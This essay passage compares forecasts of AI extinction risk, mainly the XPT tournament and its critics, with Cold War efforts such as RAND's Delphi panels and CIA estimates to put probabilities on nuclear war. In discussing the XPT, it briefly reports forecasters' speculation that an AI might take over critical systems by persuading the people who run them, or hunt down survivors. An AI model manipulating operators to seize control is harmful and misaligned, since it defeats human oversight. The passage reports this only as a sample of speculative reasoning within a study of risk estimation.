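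The same technique works badly when the danger comes from people. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal tries it on terrorism, using data on over 13,000 attacks across fifty years. The number of deaths per attack follows a clear mathematical pattern, and extending that pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next fifty years. He advises against taking this estimate seriously. The pattern holds across three orders of magnitude, and he extended it across seven more. If the plotted line curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. The line's slope also changed considerably during the fifty years.

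For AI there is no such trend to extrapolate. Several researchers have tried to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it would match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those about asteroids. Even if the estimate were right, it could not be used to tell whether people would lose control of such a system.

Engineers can also estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by breaking it into steps. A reactor may never have melted down, but its operators know how often pumps fail and how often the backup fails too. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman proposes estimating the risk of a major nuclear war this way. He concedes that the method is hard to transfer from engineering and that a thorough analysis would require much more research. But he thinks the exercise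 can also reveal paths to war that people would otherwise overlook.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can go badly wrong when the steps are connected. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. As titotal explains, the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, since a candidate who has survived the early ones is probably stronger than he looked. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe often have this form. A company's failure to control one system, for example, would be a reason to expect trouble with the next, so multiplying the two risks as if they were independent would understate the danger.

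Separate figures for the steps are still useful because they can expose a contradiction. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at one in a million. She says she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if AI enabled a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid for a day, and she gives such an attack a 1% chance. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so extinction by this path alone is ten times as likely as her original total. She has to change at least one of the three figures, and she can find this out without waiting to see what happens. A strategist who had put a number on Moscow's decision to attack could have faced the same kind of check, although passing it would not have shown that the number was right.

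### Judgment

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a judgment still needs a basis in one or the other, and that calling the number subjective excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They read the written reasons forecasters gave in the XPT, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The forecasters were speculating rather than using quantitative models, especially about the chance of a bad outcome once powerful AI exists. They suggested that AI might take over critical systems by persuading the people who operate them, that it might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Their estimates differed by orders of magnitude.

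Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters cannot cite their past success as evidence either. Being good at calling elections does not show skill at forecasting extinction, and the usual scores barely change when a forecaster habitually overestimates the chance of very rare events. A better model would still require guesswork. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that anyone estimating such a risk must allow for the chance that the estimate is mistaken, and no model can calculate the chance that it is wrong.

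This is a serious criticism of the XPT's numbers, but the critics could make it only because the forecasters had written down their reasons, which let readers ask why an AI would care about the planet's temperature. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the tournament's transparency. They contrast it with surveys that report only the combined numbers of many researchers, and they think policymakers should ignore those surveys. The complaint that the strategists hid their assumptions therefore applies much more to such surveys than to the XPT.

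### What a government owes the people it burdens

A government has to give reasons for a law because people can't ignore it the way they can ignore published odds for the Kentucky Derby. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models. It would hurt companies and users who benefit from open models, and a minister who had only a forecaster's hunch could not explain to them why they should accept it.

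The size of the harm makes the problem worse. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. A 0.01% chance means 800,000. If forecasters cannot say why the risk is 1% and not 0.01%, the policy may depend on a choice that nobody has justified.

The principle is too strong if governments apply it strictly. Reasonable people disagreed about whether Moscow might launch a surprise attack, and a government had to act on one belief or the other when it decided how many missiles to build. Almost any decision to prepare or not prepare for an unprecedented danger relies on beliefs that somebody can reasonably reject. The weaker demand, that officials explain their reasons to the people who pay, is much harder to dispute. A probability can be only part of that explanation.

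A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that officials need to know how much a policy would change the risk. For asteroids, scientists can calculate the danger with and without a system to deflect them. For AI, there is no clear baseline in which nobody acts, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product. Two forecasters could both say 5% and disagree about whether a law would help. This objection would hold even if the 5% were well founded. Forecasters could partly answer it by giving one probability with the law and another without it, though they would need to justify both figures.

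### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that averaging many forecasts would cancel out the errors, because they think most of the errors are overestimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who share that belief. In the AI safety community, a high "p(doom)", meaning a person's probability of an AI catastrophe, can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasters aren't neutral either, since many belong to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously. A few elections would reveal a shared bias towards incumbents among election forecasters, but nothing comparable will correct a shared bias about extinction.

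Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score. Its penalty for dismissing a risk that comes true has no limit, so they argue that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range. Suppose she finds three values for a risk equally plausible: 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. The score gives her a reason to report the average, about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. But given those beliefs, 3.4% is also the probability she should use to place a bet or plan a budget, so this is not really a bias. The dispute is about whether she has good reason to take the 1 in 10 as seriously as the other values, which a scoring rule cannot settle.

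The way researchers ask the question can have a much larger effect. titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 college graduates gave median estimates of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the original 2%.

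He attributes most of the difference to anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay close to numbers they have just seen. The lightning example may have lowered the answers, or the percentage format may have raised them, since people rarely express very small risks as percentages. The survey shows how little a number can mean when it comes from someone with no settled view, but not whether experts' estimates are too high or too low.

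Misplaced modesty can also raise an estimate. titotal imagines asking a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. The friend thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. But titotal, who is sceptical of extinction estimates, also lists biases that lower them. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and don't pursue them. Without outcomes to compare with the forecasts, nobody can measure which set of biases is stronger.

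### Forecasts of milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on capability tests or economic effects. These milestones are numerous and arrive within a few years, so success at predicting some is evidence that a forecaster will do well on others. The policies involved also tend to be less drastic. Preparing for job market disruption does not require the same justification as halting research.

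Milestones that matter are hard to find. Metaculus asked whether there would be "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they took this forecast at face value, they would agree that managing the transition to such machines should be a global priority. But the question resolves on how well a machine does in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought 96% was about right on that definition, but that the forecast hardly mattered for policy. In their view, exam results do not even help predict whether AI will replace workers.

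Whoever wrote the question had little choice but to use an exam. People disagree about what general intelligence is, so a question about it can't be resolved unless it is replaced with something a judge can check, and an exam is easy to check. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same problem with their Olympiad bet. Some checkable questions are directly about what people care about, as the test-ban question of 1963 was about the treaty. But an exam is a proxy for general intelligence, so a forecast of the result is useful only to the extent that passing the exam indicates general intelligence.

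Narayanan and Kapoor would like to see more forecasts of direct effects, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI. These are closer to what governments need to know but harder to define. To settle a question about jobs lost to AI, someone has to decide which losses AI caused. Even an accurate forecast of every job AI will take over would leave open whether people will be able to control the systems doing the work.

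### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that make sense only if the risk of extinction is serious and urgent, especially restrictions on AI development. They recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. They say restrictions would probably increase the risk.

Another reader comments under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how its two authors can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader accepts that policies should do some good even if the danger is negligible, but asks whether they shouldn't also do some good if the danger is high.

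Narayanan and Kapoor had answered part of this in a footnote. They argue that the burden of evidence is unequal because advocates are using high estimates to justify limits on freedom, and that low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people one day used them that way. This is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a restriction, but it does not establish how large the risk is, just as an acquittal for lack of evidence does not establish innocence. The rule also works best when a government can correct its mistake later, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that concrete evidence of an extinction risk may arrive too late. Their claim that restrictions would increase the danger needs separate support, since it is also a prediction about an unprecedented event.

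The opponents of the MX missile were in a similar position. The lack of a motive for a first strike was a good reason not to rely on that scenario, but it did not show that the chance of an attack was one in a million. A government can avoid estimating the risk if a policy is cheap and useful at any level of risk, but not if the policy is expensive and worthwhile only when the risk is high.

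## Did Cold War strategy lack explicit probabilities?

Some of the nuclear strategists' colleagues estimated the probability of war, although people who contrast the strategists with AI forecasters usually assume that the strategists never put a number on the danger they wrote about. In June 1963 two researchers at RAND asked a panel how likely another major war was within ten years and within twenty-five, and RAND published the answers the following year. By then, RAND's staff had been interested in how well people predict events for more than a decade. The strategists worked alongside people who knew how to state probabilities and check them, so whatever they lacked must have been more specific than numbers.

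### The 1964 forecasting study

The questions about war were part of a larger exercise by Theodore Gordon, a RAND consultant, and Olaf Helmer, a RAND staff member, who wanted to look ten to fifty years ahead. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) pointed out that governments already planned that far ahead when they bought weapons or rebuilt cities, but had no theory for predicting what would happen, so their plans depended on somebody's intuition. Gordon and Helmer thought it better to collect experts' intuitions systematically than to leave them unstated. Karger gives much the same reason for collecting probabilities about AI.

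RAND's researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. People who disagree with the majority may have to give their reasons, which the organisers pass on to everyone else. The researchers hoped this would keep the most eminent or talkative person from dominating, and make it easier for people to change their minds than if they had taken a position in public.

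Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 35 worked at RAND and 7 were RAND consultants. The respondents sat on six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. On average, fewer than fifteen members of a panel responded in each round, so the published probabilities of war probably represent the views of about that many people.

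The automation panel shows how the questions changed between rounds. Gordon and Helmer first asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that could comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the last round they added that "comprehend" meant only that it could respond to printed questions. By then the median, or middle, answer was 1990, and half of the answers fell between 1984 and 2000. The panel had come much closer to agreement, but on a narrower question. (The people who wrote the Metaculus question on "human-machine intelligence parity" also settled for an exam.)

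When Gordon and Helmer repeated a question, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. This doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. In *Analysis of the Future* (1967), Helmer explained that respondents without strong convictions moved towards the median when they would otherwise have had to justify an extreme answer, so some of the agreement may have come from people who did not want to write out an argument.

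### A one per cent risk each year

The war panel gave its probabilities in June 1963 and again in January 1964. The median for a major war within ten years was 10% both times. Gordon and Helmer give two medians for a major war within twenty-five years, 25% in their summary and 20% in their closing comments. They say the estimates fell from the first round to the second, so the higher figure probably comes from June and the lower from January.

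Among the panellists who answered both times, nobody increased their ten-year estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original value. Gordon and Helmer thought the events of those seven months had made people more hopeful. They did not name the events, but one was the signing of the test-ban treaty in August.

If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. Over twenty-five years, a 25% chance is also about 1% a year, and a 20% chance is about 0.9%. The panel's medians were therefore consistent with each other, and they provided the kind of estimate missing from Wohlstetter's article. A reader who accepted them would expect a major war about once a century, rather than once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

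The panel also estimated how such a war would begin, assuming that one did:

| Route to a major war | Share of the probability |
|---|---|
| A political crisis escalates | 45% |
| Violence escalates in a minor war already under way | 37% |
| Inadvertence | 11% |
| A surprise attack when there is no acute crisis | 7% |

Multiplying 7% by the ten-year risk of 10% gives a 0.7% chance of a surprise attack out of the blue within ten years. The figure is rough because it combines an average with a median, and it leaves out surprise attacks launched during a crisis. But it is a probability for something close to the scenario Laird and Nitze later used to argue for new weapons. The panel thought some kind of escalation was more than ten times as likely to start a war.

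Supporters of a larger arsenal could still have credited American forces with keeping the probability as low as 7%. The panel did not estimate the risk of a surprise attack with and without new weapons, so its figures could not show whether they were right.

### What the panel thought would help

Gordon and Helmer considered the panel's estimates of the probability of war less important than its other task, suggesting ways to prevent it. The members proposed 42 measures and judged how desirable, effective and likely each one was. The most desirable included larger Western conventional forces, better protection for command systems and retaliatory weapons, and weapons on both sides that could survive an attack but could not be used to launch a surprise one. World courts and war games between American and Soviet officers ranked lower, and unilateral steps towards disarmament ranked last. Gordon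 and Helmer were struck by the lack of significantly new ideas.

Gordon and Helmer then asked each member how far the probability of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures he favoured. The median ten-year estimate dropped by 75%, and the median twenty-five-year estimate by 70%. But the median reduction in members' individual estimates was only 25% for ten years and 33% for twenty-five.

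Both calculations can be right. Suppose three people put the risk at 2%, 10% and 20% without the measures, and at 1.5%, 2.5% and 20% with them. The group's median falls by 75%, from 10% to 2.5%, entirely because the second person expects the measures to work well. The individual reductions are 25%, 75% and 0%, so the median reduction is 25%.

Gordon and Helmer printed both sets of results, but they used the more optimistic one in their sketch of the world in 1984. They wrote in the sketch that the chance of avoiding a third world war was 80 to 85% and that the right policies could raise it to 95%. That would remove at least two-thirds of the risk. A minister who read only the sketch would not have learned that the typical panellist expected a much smaller benefit.

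### How far they trusted the numbers

Gordon and Helmer wrote that "no claims are made, or can be made" for the reliability of the predictions. They had few respondents, whose knowledge was uneven, and some dropped out between rounds. They thought many of the questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous. They also noticed that respondents agreed much less about more distant events. When the median date for an event was a given number of years away, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about that many years. For an event expected in 2000, the middle half would run from about 1988 to 2024.

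They defended the method by arguing that committee discussion also suffers from uneven knowledge and vague questions, and leaves less for others to inspect. This is a good reason to prefer the study to a committee's unrecorded hunch, but it does not show whether 10% was roughly right or ten times too high.

One panellist objected that publishing a forecast could change the outcome. A frightening probability of war might lead governments to prevent it, and a respondent who expected this might exaggerate the risk to make them act. He might also find that no number was correct, since announcing any number would change the risk. Gordon and Helmer accepted that people might exaggerate but said an honest forecast was still possible.

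Suppose that the risk of war is 25% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that each percentage point in a published forecast lowers the risk by half a point. A published forecast of 25% would be wrong, because it would reduce the risk to 12.5%, but a forecast of 16.7% would reduce the risk to exactly that figure. Gordon and Helmer drew a graph to show that a consistent forecast exists whether publication raises the risk or lowers it. Their proof answers the logical objection, but a forecaster would need to know how governments respond to forecasts to find the right number. Gordon and Helmer did not think that publishing their own panels' answers would change history.

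Many of the other panels' predictions came true, according to RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), which mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives. But the panels' median forecasts also included a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and people on Mars by 2000. They put the world's population in 2000 at about 5.1 billion, but it was about 6 billion.

A list of successes and failures cannot show how good the panels were, because anyone can pick examples to suit their view. But for many items, respondents gave the year by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. If those dates were well calibrated, about half of the events should have happened by their dates. This makes it possible to test the panels' technology forecasts as a group, even if little can be concluded from a single forecast of war.

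### Strike or wait

Probabilities were common in strategic theory too, but they often served as inputs to an argument rather than as predictions. For example, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, examined how a new weapon or a change in where it was based would affect the Soviet Union's reasons for attacking.

In his model the Soviet Union can either launch an all-out nuclear attack ("Strike") or do anything else ("Wait"). Waiting is best if the United States also waits, but it leaves the Soviet Union exposed if the United States strikes first. The choice depends on three outcomes, which Soviet leaders value at N for no war, F for a war in which they strike first, and S for a war in which they are struck first. Let q be the probability that they give to an American attack. Then:

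- Striking is worth F.
- Waiting is worth (1 − q) × N + q × S, since it leads to no war with probability 1 − q and to being struck with probability q.

The Soviet Union waits as long as waiting is worth more than striking. The two options are worth the same when q, the probability Soviet leaders assign to an American attack, reaches (N − F) / (N − S), which Ellsberg called the critical risk. If they think an attack is more likely than that, they will strike, even though they would much prefer peace.

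Ellsberg used the model to criticise a plan to place unprotected missiles in Europe. Although the missiles would add to American firepower, they would do little to make a Soviet first strike less attractive, because the Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack. They would do much more to make being struck first worse for the Soviet Union. Ellsberg gave no values for the outcomes. The values below are invented, with 0 for no war and −100 for being struck first before the missiles are deployed.

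| Outcome for the Soviet Union | Without the missiles | With the missiles |
|---|---|---|
| No war (N) | 0 | 0 |
| It strikes first (F) | −60 | −62 |
| It is struck first (S) | −100 | −150 |
| Critical risk | 60% | 41% |

Suppose Soviet leaders think there is a 50% chance of an American attack. Without the missiles, waiting is worth −50 and striking −60, so they wait. With the missiles, waiting is worth −75 and striking −62, so they strike. The missiles make every kind of war worse for the Soviet Union but also make it more willing to start one. They might also lead Soviet leaders to think an American attack is more likely, because the United States would gain more from striking first.

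The same conclusion holds for other values, as long as the new missiles worsen S enough compared with F. Without knowing how likely war was, an official could learn from the model that submarines, which are hard to destroy, were a safer purchase than exposed missiles.

However, Ellsberg never gave a value for q or said how likely he thought a Soviet attack was. His model includes a symbol for the American estimate of that probability. He said the estimate would never be zero, because American analysts might be mistaken about Soviet motives, conditions might change, and a Soviet commander might act impulsively or without orders, but he did not put a number on any of these risks. Years of peace could not show him wrong, because they are compatible with any payoffs as long as Soviet leaders thought an American attack sufficiently unlikely.

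Ellsberg himself described the framework as "at most" a machine for asking useful questions and testing other people's answers. He also complained that policymakers rejected such models as too simple and then made decisions using cruder ones they never wrote down. His paper answers the complaint about hidden assumptions well, because a critic can see exactly which values matter, but it does not answer the complaint that no outcome tested the strategists' claims. Reading the 41% in the table as a forecast of war would be the mistake that Rapoport's reviewer feared.

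### Accidents and invasions

Other analysts worked on events that were easier to define. In 1958 Fred Iklé and two RAND colleagues studied the risk that a nuclear weapon would explode by accident or without authorisation. No such explosion had ever happened, so they could not estimate the risk by counting past cases. But that record did not prove that the risk was zero, especially if crews were about to handle weapons far more often.

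Suppose a military has moved nuclear weapons 10,000 times without an explosion. If the risk per move were one in 10,000, the chance of such a record would still be 37%. Over the next 100,000 moves, the same risk would make at least one explosion almost certain. A clean record is therefore not enough to rule out a dangerous level of risk, although this calculation does not establish the true level. Iklé and his colleagues recommended safeguards, including locks on the weapons, that were worth having even if nobody could agree on the exact probability.

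In 1951, CIA estimators wrote that there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the estimators, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Unlike most claims about nuclear war, this one had a deadline. The year ended without an attack, so anybody could have scored the estimates. Kent's 65% would have received a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.04 for the colleague at 20% and 0.64 for the one at 80%. The CIA produced many estimates, and over the years scores like these could have shown which analysts were better. In a 1964 article, Kent proposed fixed numerical ranges for words such as "probable" so that readers would at least know what the writer meant, but he did not propose scoring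 anyone.

From the late 1960s the CIA also experimented with Bayesian analysis, a method of revising a probability as evidence arrives. One trial assessed the risk of a Soviet attack on China after the border clashes of 1969. An analyst using the method judges how much more likely each new report would be if an attack were coming than if it were not. Suppose he starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and learns of troop movements that he considers three times as likely if an attack is coming. The odds become 3 to 9, and the probability rises to 25%.

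A colleague who disagrees can now ask whether the troop movements deserved a factor of three. This makes the analyst's reasoning easier to inspect than if the analyst had given only the 25%, and easier to inspect than the reasoning behind many published estimates of AI risk. But the factors are still judgments. If the analysts habitually overestimate how revealing troop movements are, they can find out only by comparing their estimates with many outcomes.

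### RAND's experiments with accuracy

RAND had planned such comparisons from the start. Sixteen years before the war panel met, Olaf Helmer proposed in *An Experiment in Estimation* (Helmer-Hirschberg 1947) to measure how reliably available personnel could predict, and to test whether larger groups or more information would help. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé 2020) describes how Kaplan and colleagues compared the predictive success of different groups in 1950.

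Dalkey summarised this early work in *The Delphi Method* (1969). The precision and definiteness of people's estimates gave some indication of how successful their short-term predictions would be, and background knowledge helped a little. Both effects largely disappeared when the researchers combined individual estimates into a group prediction.

The Delphi method grew out of a study in the early 1950s in which Norman Dalkey and Helmer had experts estimate, over several rounds, how many atomic bombs an attack would require. The estimates converged, but nobody could check them without fighting the war. To test whether the method made people more accurate, RAND had to use questions with known answers.

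In 1968 Dalkey compared face-to-face discussion with anonymous feedback, using students from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who answered about 350 questions that an almanac could settle. Discussion more often than not made a group's estimates less accurate, while anonymous feedback more often than not improved them. Dalkey also found that a group's average error grew with the spread of its answers, and that people's ratings of their own competence contained useful information. He thought that researchers might combine the spread and the self-ratings to give an answer an accuracy score before anyone knew the truth.

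This would have been very useful for forecasts of war, but the relationship came from facts that were already known. A group that is rightly confident about the length of a river may still be wrong to feel confident about Soviet intentions. Dalkey himself placed long-range forecasting "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse".

RAND's researchers then moved closer to real forecasting. In November 1965, twenty members of UCLA's business faculty predicted ten economic indices for the end of that year and for 1966. Helmer compared the whole group's median with that of the members who considered themselves most competent on each index. The self-described experts were closer in about two-thirds of the twenty cases, which is encouraging but could easily have been luck. In *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown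 (1971) found that Delphi worked at least as well on short-range predictions as on almanac questions. They obtained satisfactory answers to only 32 of their 40 questions, an early sign of how hard it is to write questions that resolve.

The experiment most like a modern tournament took place in 1970. Brown (1973), in *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, describes how 31 UCLA students forecast economic, political and military quantities for that December. In July, they gave probabilities for a range of possible values, and Brown scored them once he knew the outcomes. The true values tended to be ones the students had considered unlikely, which showed that they were overconfident, as people in earlier experiments had been. Brown tried to correct for this by averaging the forecasts in several ways, four decades before the Good Judgment Project tried to improve on its own crowd's average.

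By the early 1970s, RAND had a two-deadline question about war, a published set of probabilities, and people who knew how to score forecasts. But Brown's forecasters were students, and Helmer's were business professors predicting the economy. The work does not seem to have produced a public record of how well leading strategists forecast the crises, treaties and weapons programmes of their own time. Such a record would have shown whether the people most confident about Soviet behaviour could predict any of it, though it would not have settled how likely nuclear war was.

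The Delphi method also made a forecasting track record less likely. Gordon and Helmer listed their respondents by profession and did not attach names to answers. Anonymity protected a junior analyst who disagreed with a famous one, and it probably made the answers more honest. It also meant that no individual was accountable for the 10% estimate. If war had broken out in 1966, readers could have blamed the panel but not the member who had said 1%. When peace lasted, no one gained a reputation for predicting it. Green's complaint that strategists could keep their standing whatever happened would have applied equally to the panel's members.

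### The committee on preventing nuclear war

In the 1980s the National Research Council, part of the American National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to consider how the behavioural and social sciences could help prevent nuclear war. The committee sponsored Tetlock's edited volume *Behavior, society, and nuclear war* (1989), whose contributors reviewed research on crises, public opinion, the causes of great-power wars and security negotiations. According to the book's description, much supposed expert knowledge about how to prevent a nuclear war "cannot be defended as more than educated opinion". Green had made almost the same accusation twenty-five years earlier, but this time the scientific establishment backed it.

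Tetlock has traced his interest in forecasting to his work with this committee as a young psychologist. In the early 1980s many liberal experts feared that President Reagan's policies would strengthen the hardliners in Moscow, while many conservatives doubted that the Soviet system could reform itself. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began to liberalise. Few on either side had predicted this, but conservatives soon said that American pressure had forced the change, and liberals said that the Soviet economy would have forced it anyway.

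The arms race had produced the same kind of argument about why no attack had come, and Tetlock saw that debating the past further would not settle it. He began asking experts how likely political events were to happen by set dates, so that he could compare their probabilities with what happened and with each other. Over the next two decades he tested specialists in world politics as RAND had tested students and business professors. To persuade them to take part, he promised not to publish their names.

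## What the gap between superforecasters and AI experts shows

In 2022 Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, in which experts and superforecasters debated dangers as far ahead as 2100. Alexander (2023), in *The Extinction Tournament*, says the plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction, so that the two groups would converge on good estimates. They did not converge, and the institute ran a second project to find out why.

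### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. There must have been 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although published accounts disagree about which group was larger. A summary of the AI results that Hadshar wrote with the institute puts the number of superforecasters at 80, but its own table shows 88 of them answering the AI questions. The experts' fields included nuclear war, climate and biology as well as AI, and only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions.

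The participants forecast in four stages, first alone and then in online teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members of the merged teams debated the questions again and revised their individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

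The organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction after the event, so they gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast more accurately. They also paid for accuracy on short-range questions and used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030.

An event counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history would qualify, since the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's people but took decades. Extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000, so it did not require everyone to die.

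### The forecasts

The median forecasts for AI were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The median AI expert thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. But Hadshar reports that the five experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.24%, lower than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

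The gap also narrows for later deadlines. The experts' median probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and 8 times by 2100. The first ratio deserves little weight, because few people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-100,000 chance. Still, the pattern suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

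The two groups disagreed less about whether anyone would survive an AI catastrophe. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough estimate of the share of AI catastrophes that would end in extinction, which is about 25% for the experts and about 18% for the superforecasters. The estimate is rough because the ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believed. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figures give about 2%. Alexander's explanation is that some people would survive a nuclear war in bunkers or on remote islands, whereas an AI could hunt survivors down.

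The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, and the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear and biological extinction, but that the gap was much larger for AI. Some of that difference is unavoidable when the gaps are measured in percentage points, because the superforecasters' nuclear figure is so low. Even if the experts had put nuclear extinction at ten times that figure, the groups would have been less than one point apart, compared with 2.6 points for AI. The experts' greater worry about other dangers suggests that part of the gap over AI has nothing to do with AI itself.

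The experts' median probability for a catastrophe from any cause was 20%, a little over twice the superforecasters' 9%. For extinction, the experts gave 6%, six times the superforecasters' 1%. The two groups were therefore closer, in relative terms, on the less extreme outcome, for which there are at least some historical near misses.

The superforecasters might have been less worried because they did not expect AI to become very powerful. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Hadshar reads this as a more than fourfold increase for the superforecasters. But the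 new question did not say that AI had to cause the extinction, and 1% and 6% are also the medians that superforecasters and experts had given for extinction from any cause, so the broader question may explain some of the rise. The two groups remained far apart even when both assumed AGI.

The two groups disagreed much less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the different dangers, so an official who only had to decide where the next researcher should work would not have needed to know which group was right. But when the organisers asked the groups after the tournament to allocate $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such dangers, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second.

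*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share good arguments. Answers in RAND's Delphi panels had usually converged between rounds, but panellists could avoid having to justify an extreme answer by moving towards the median. In the XPT, participants could win prizes for justifying their answers, so they had less reason to agree for convenience.

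### The 2023 follow-up

Some readers of the results suspected that the participants had not argued for long enough, or that the people best able to explain the danger had not taken part. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. To find them, the institute began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

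The researchers wanted to help explain the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts, so they chose people who disagreed strongly. The gap between these two groups therefore doesn't measure how far superforecasters and AI experts disagree in general.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read essays by Holden Karnofsky on the danger and could question specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds.

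They forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Range | Median at the end | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

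The two groups' final ranges almost touch, so the most worried sceptic's estimate was closer to that of the least worried member of the concerned group than to those of some fellow sceptics. The medians hardly changed. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to policy responses to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than these three had expected. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a precedent, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared.

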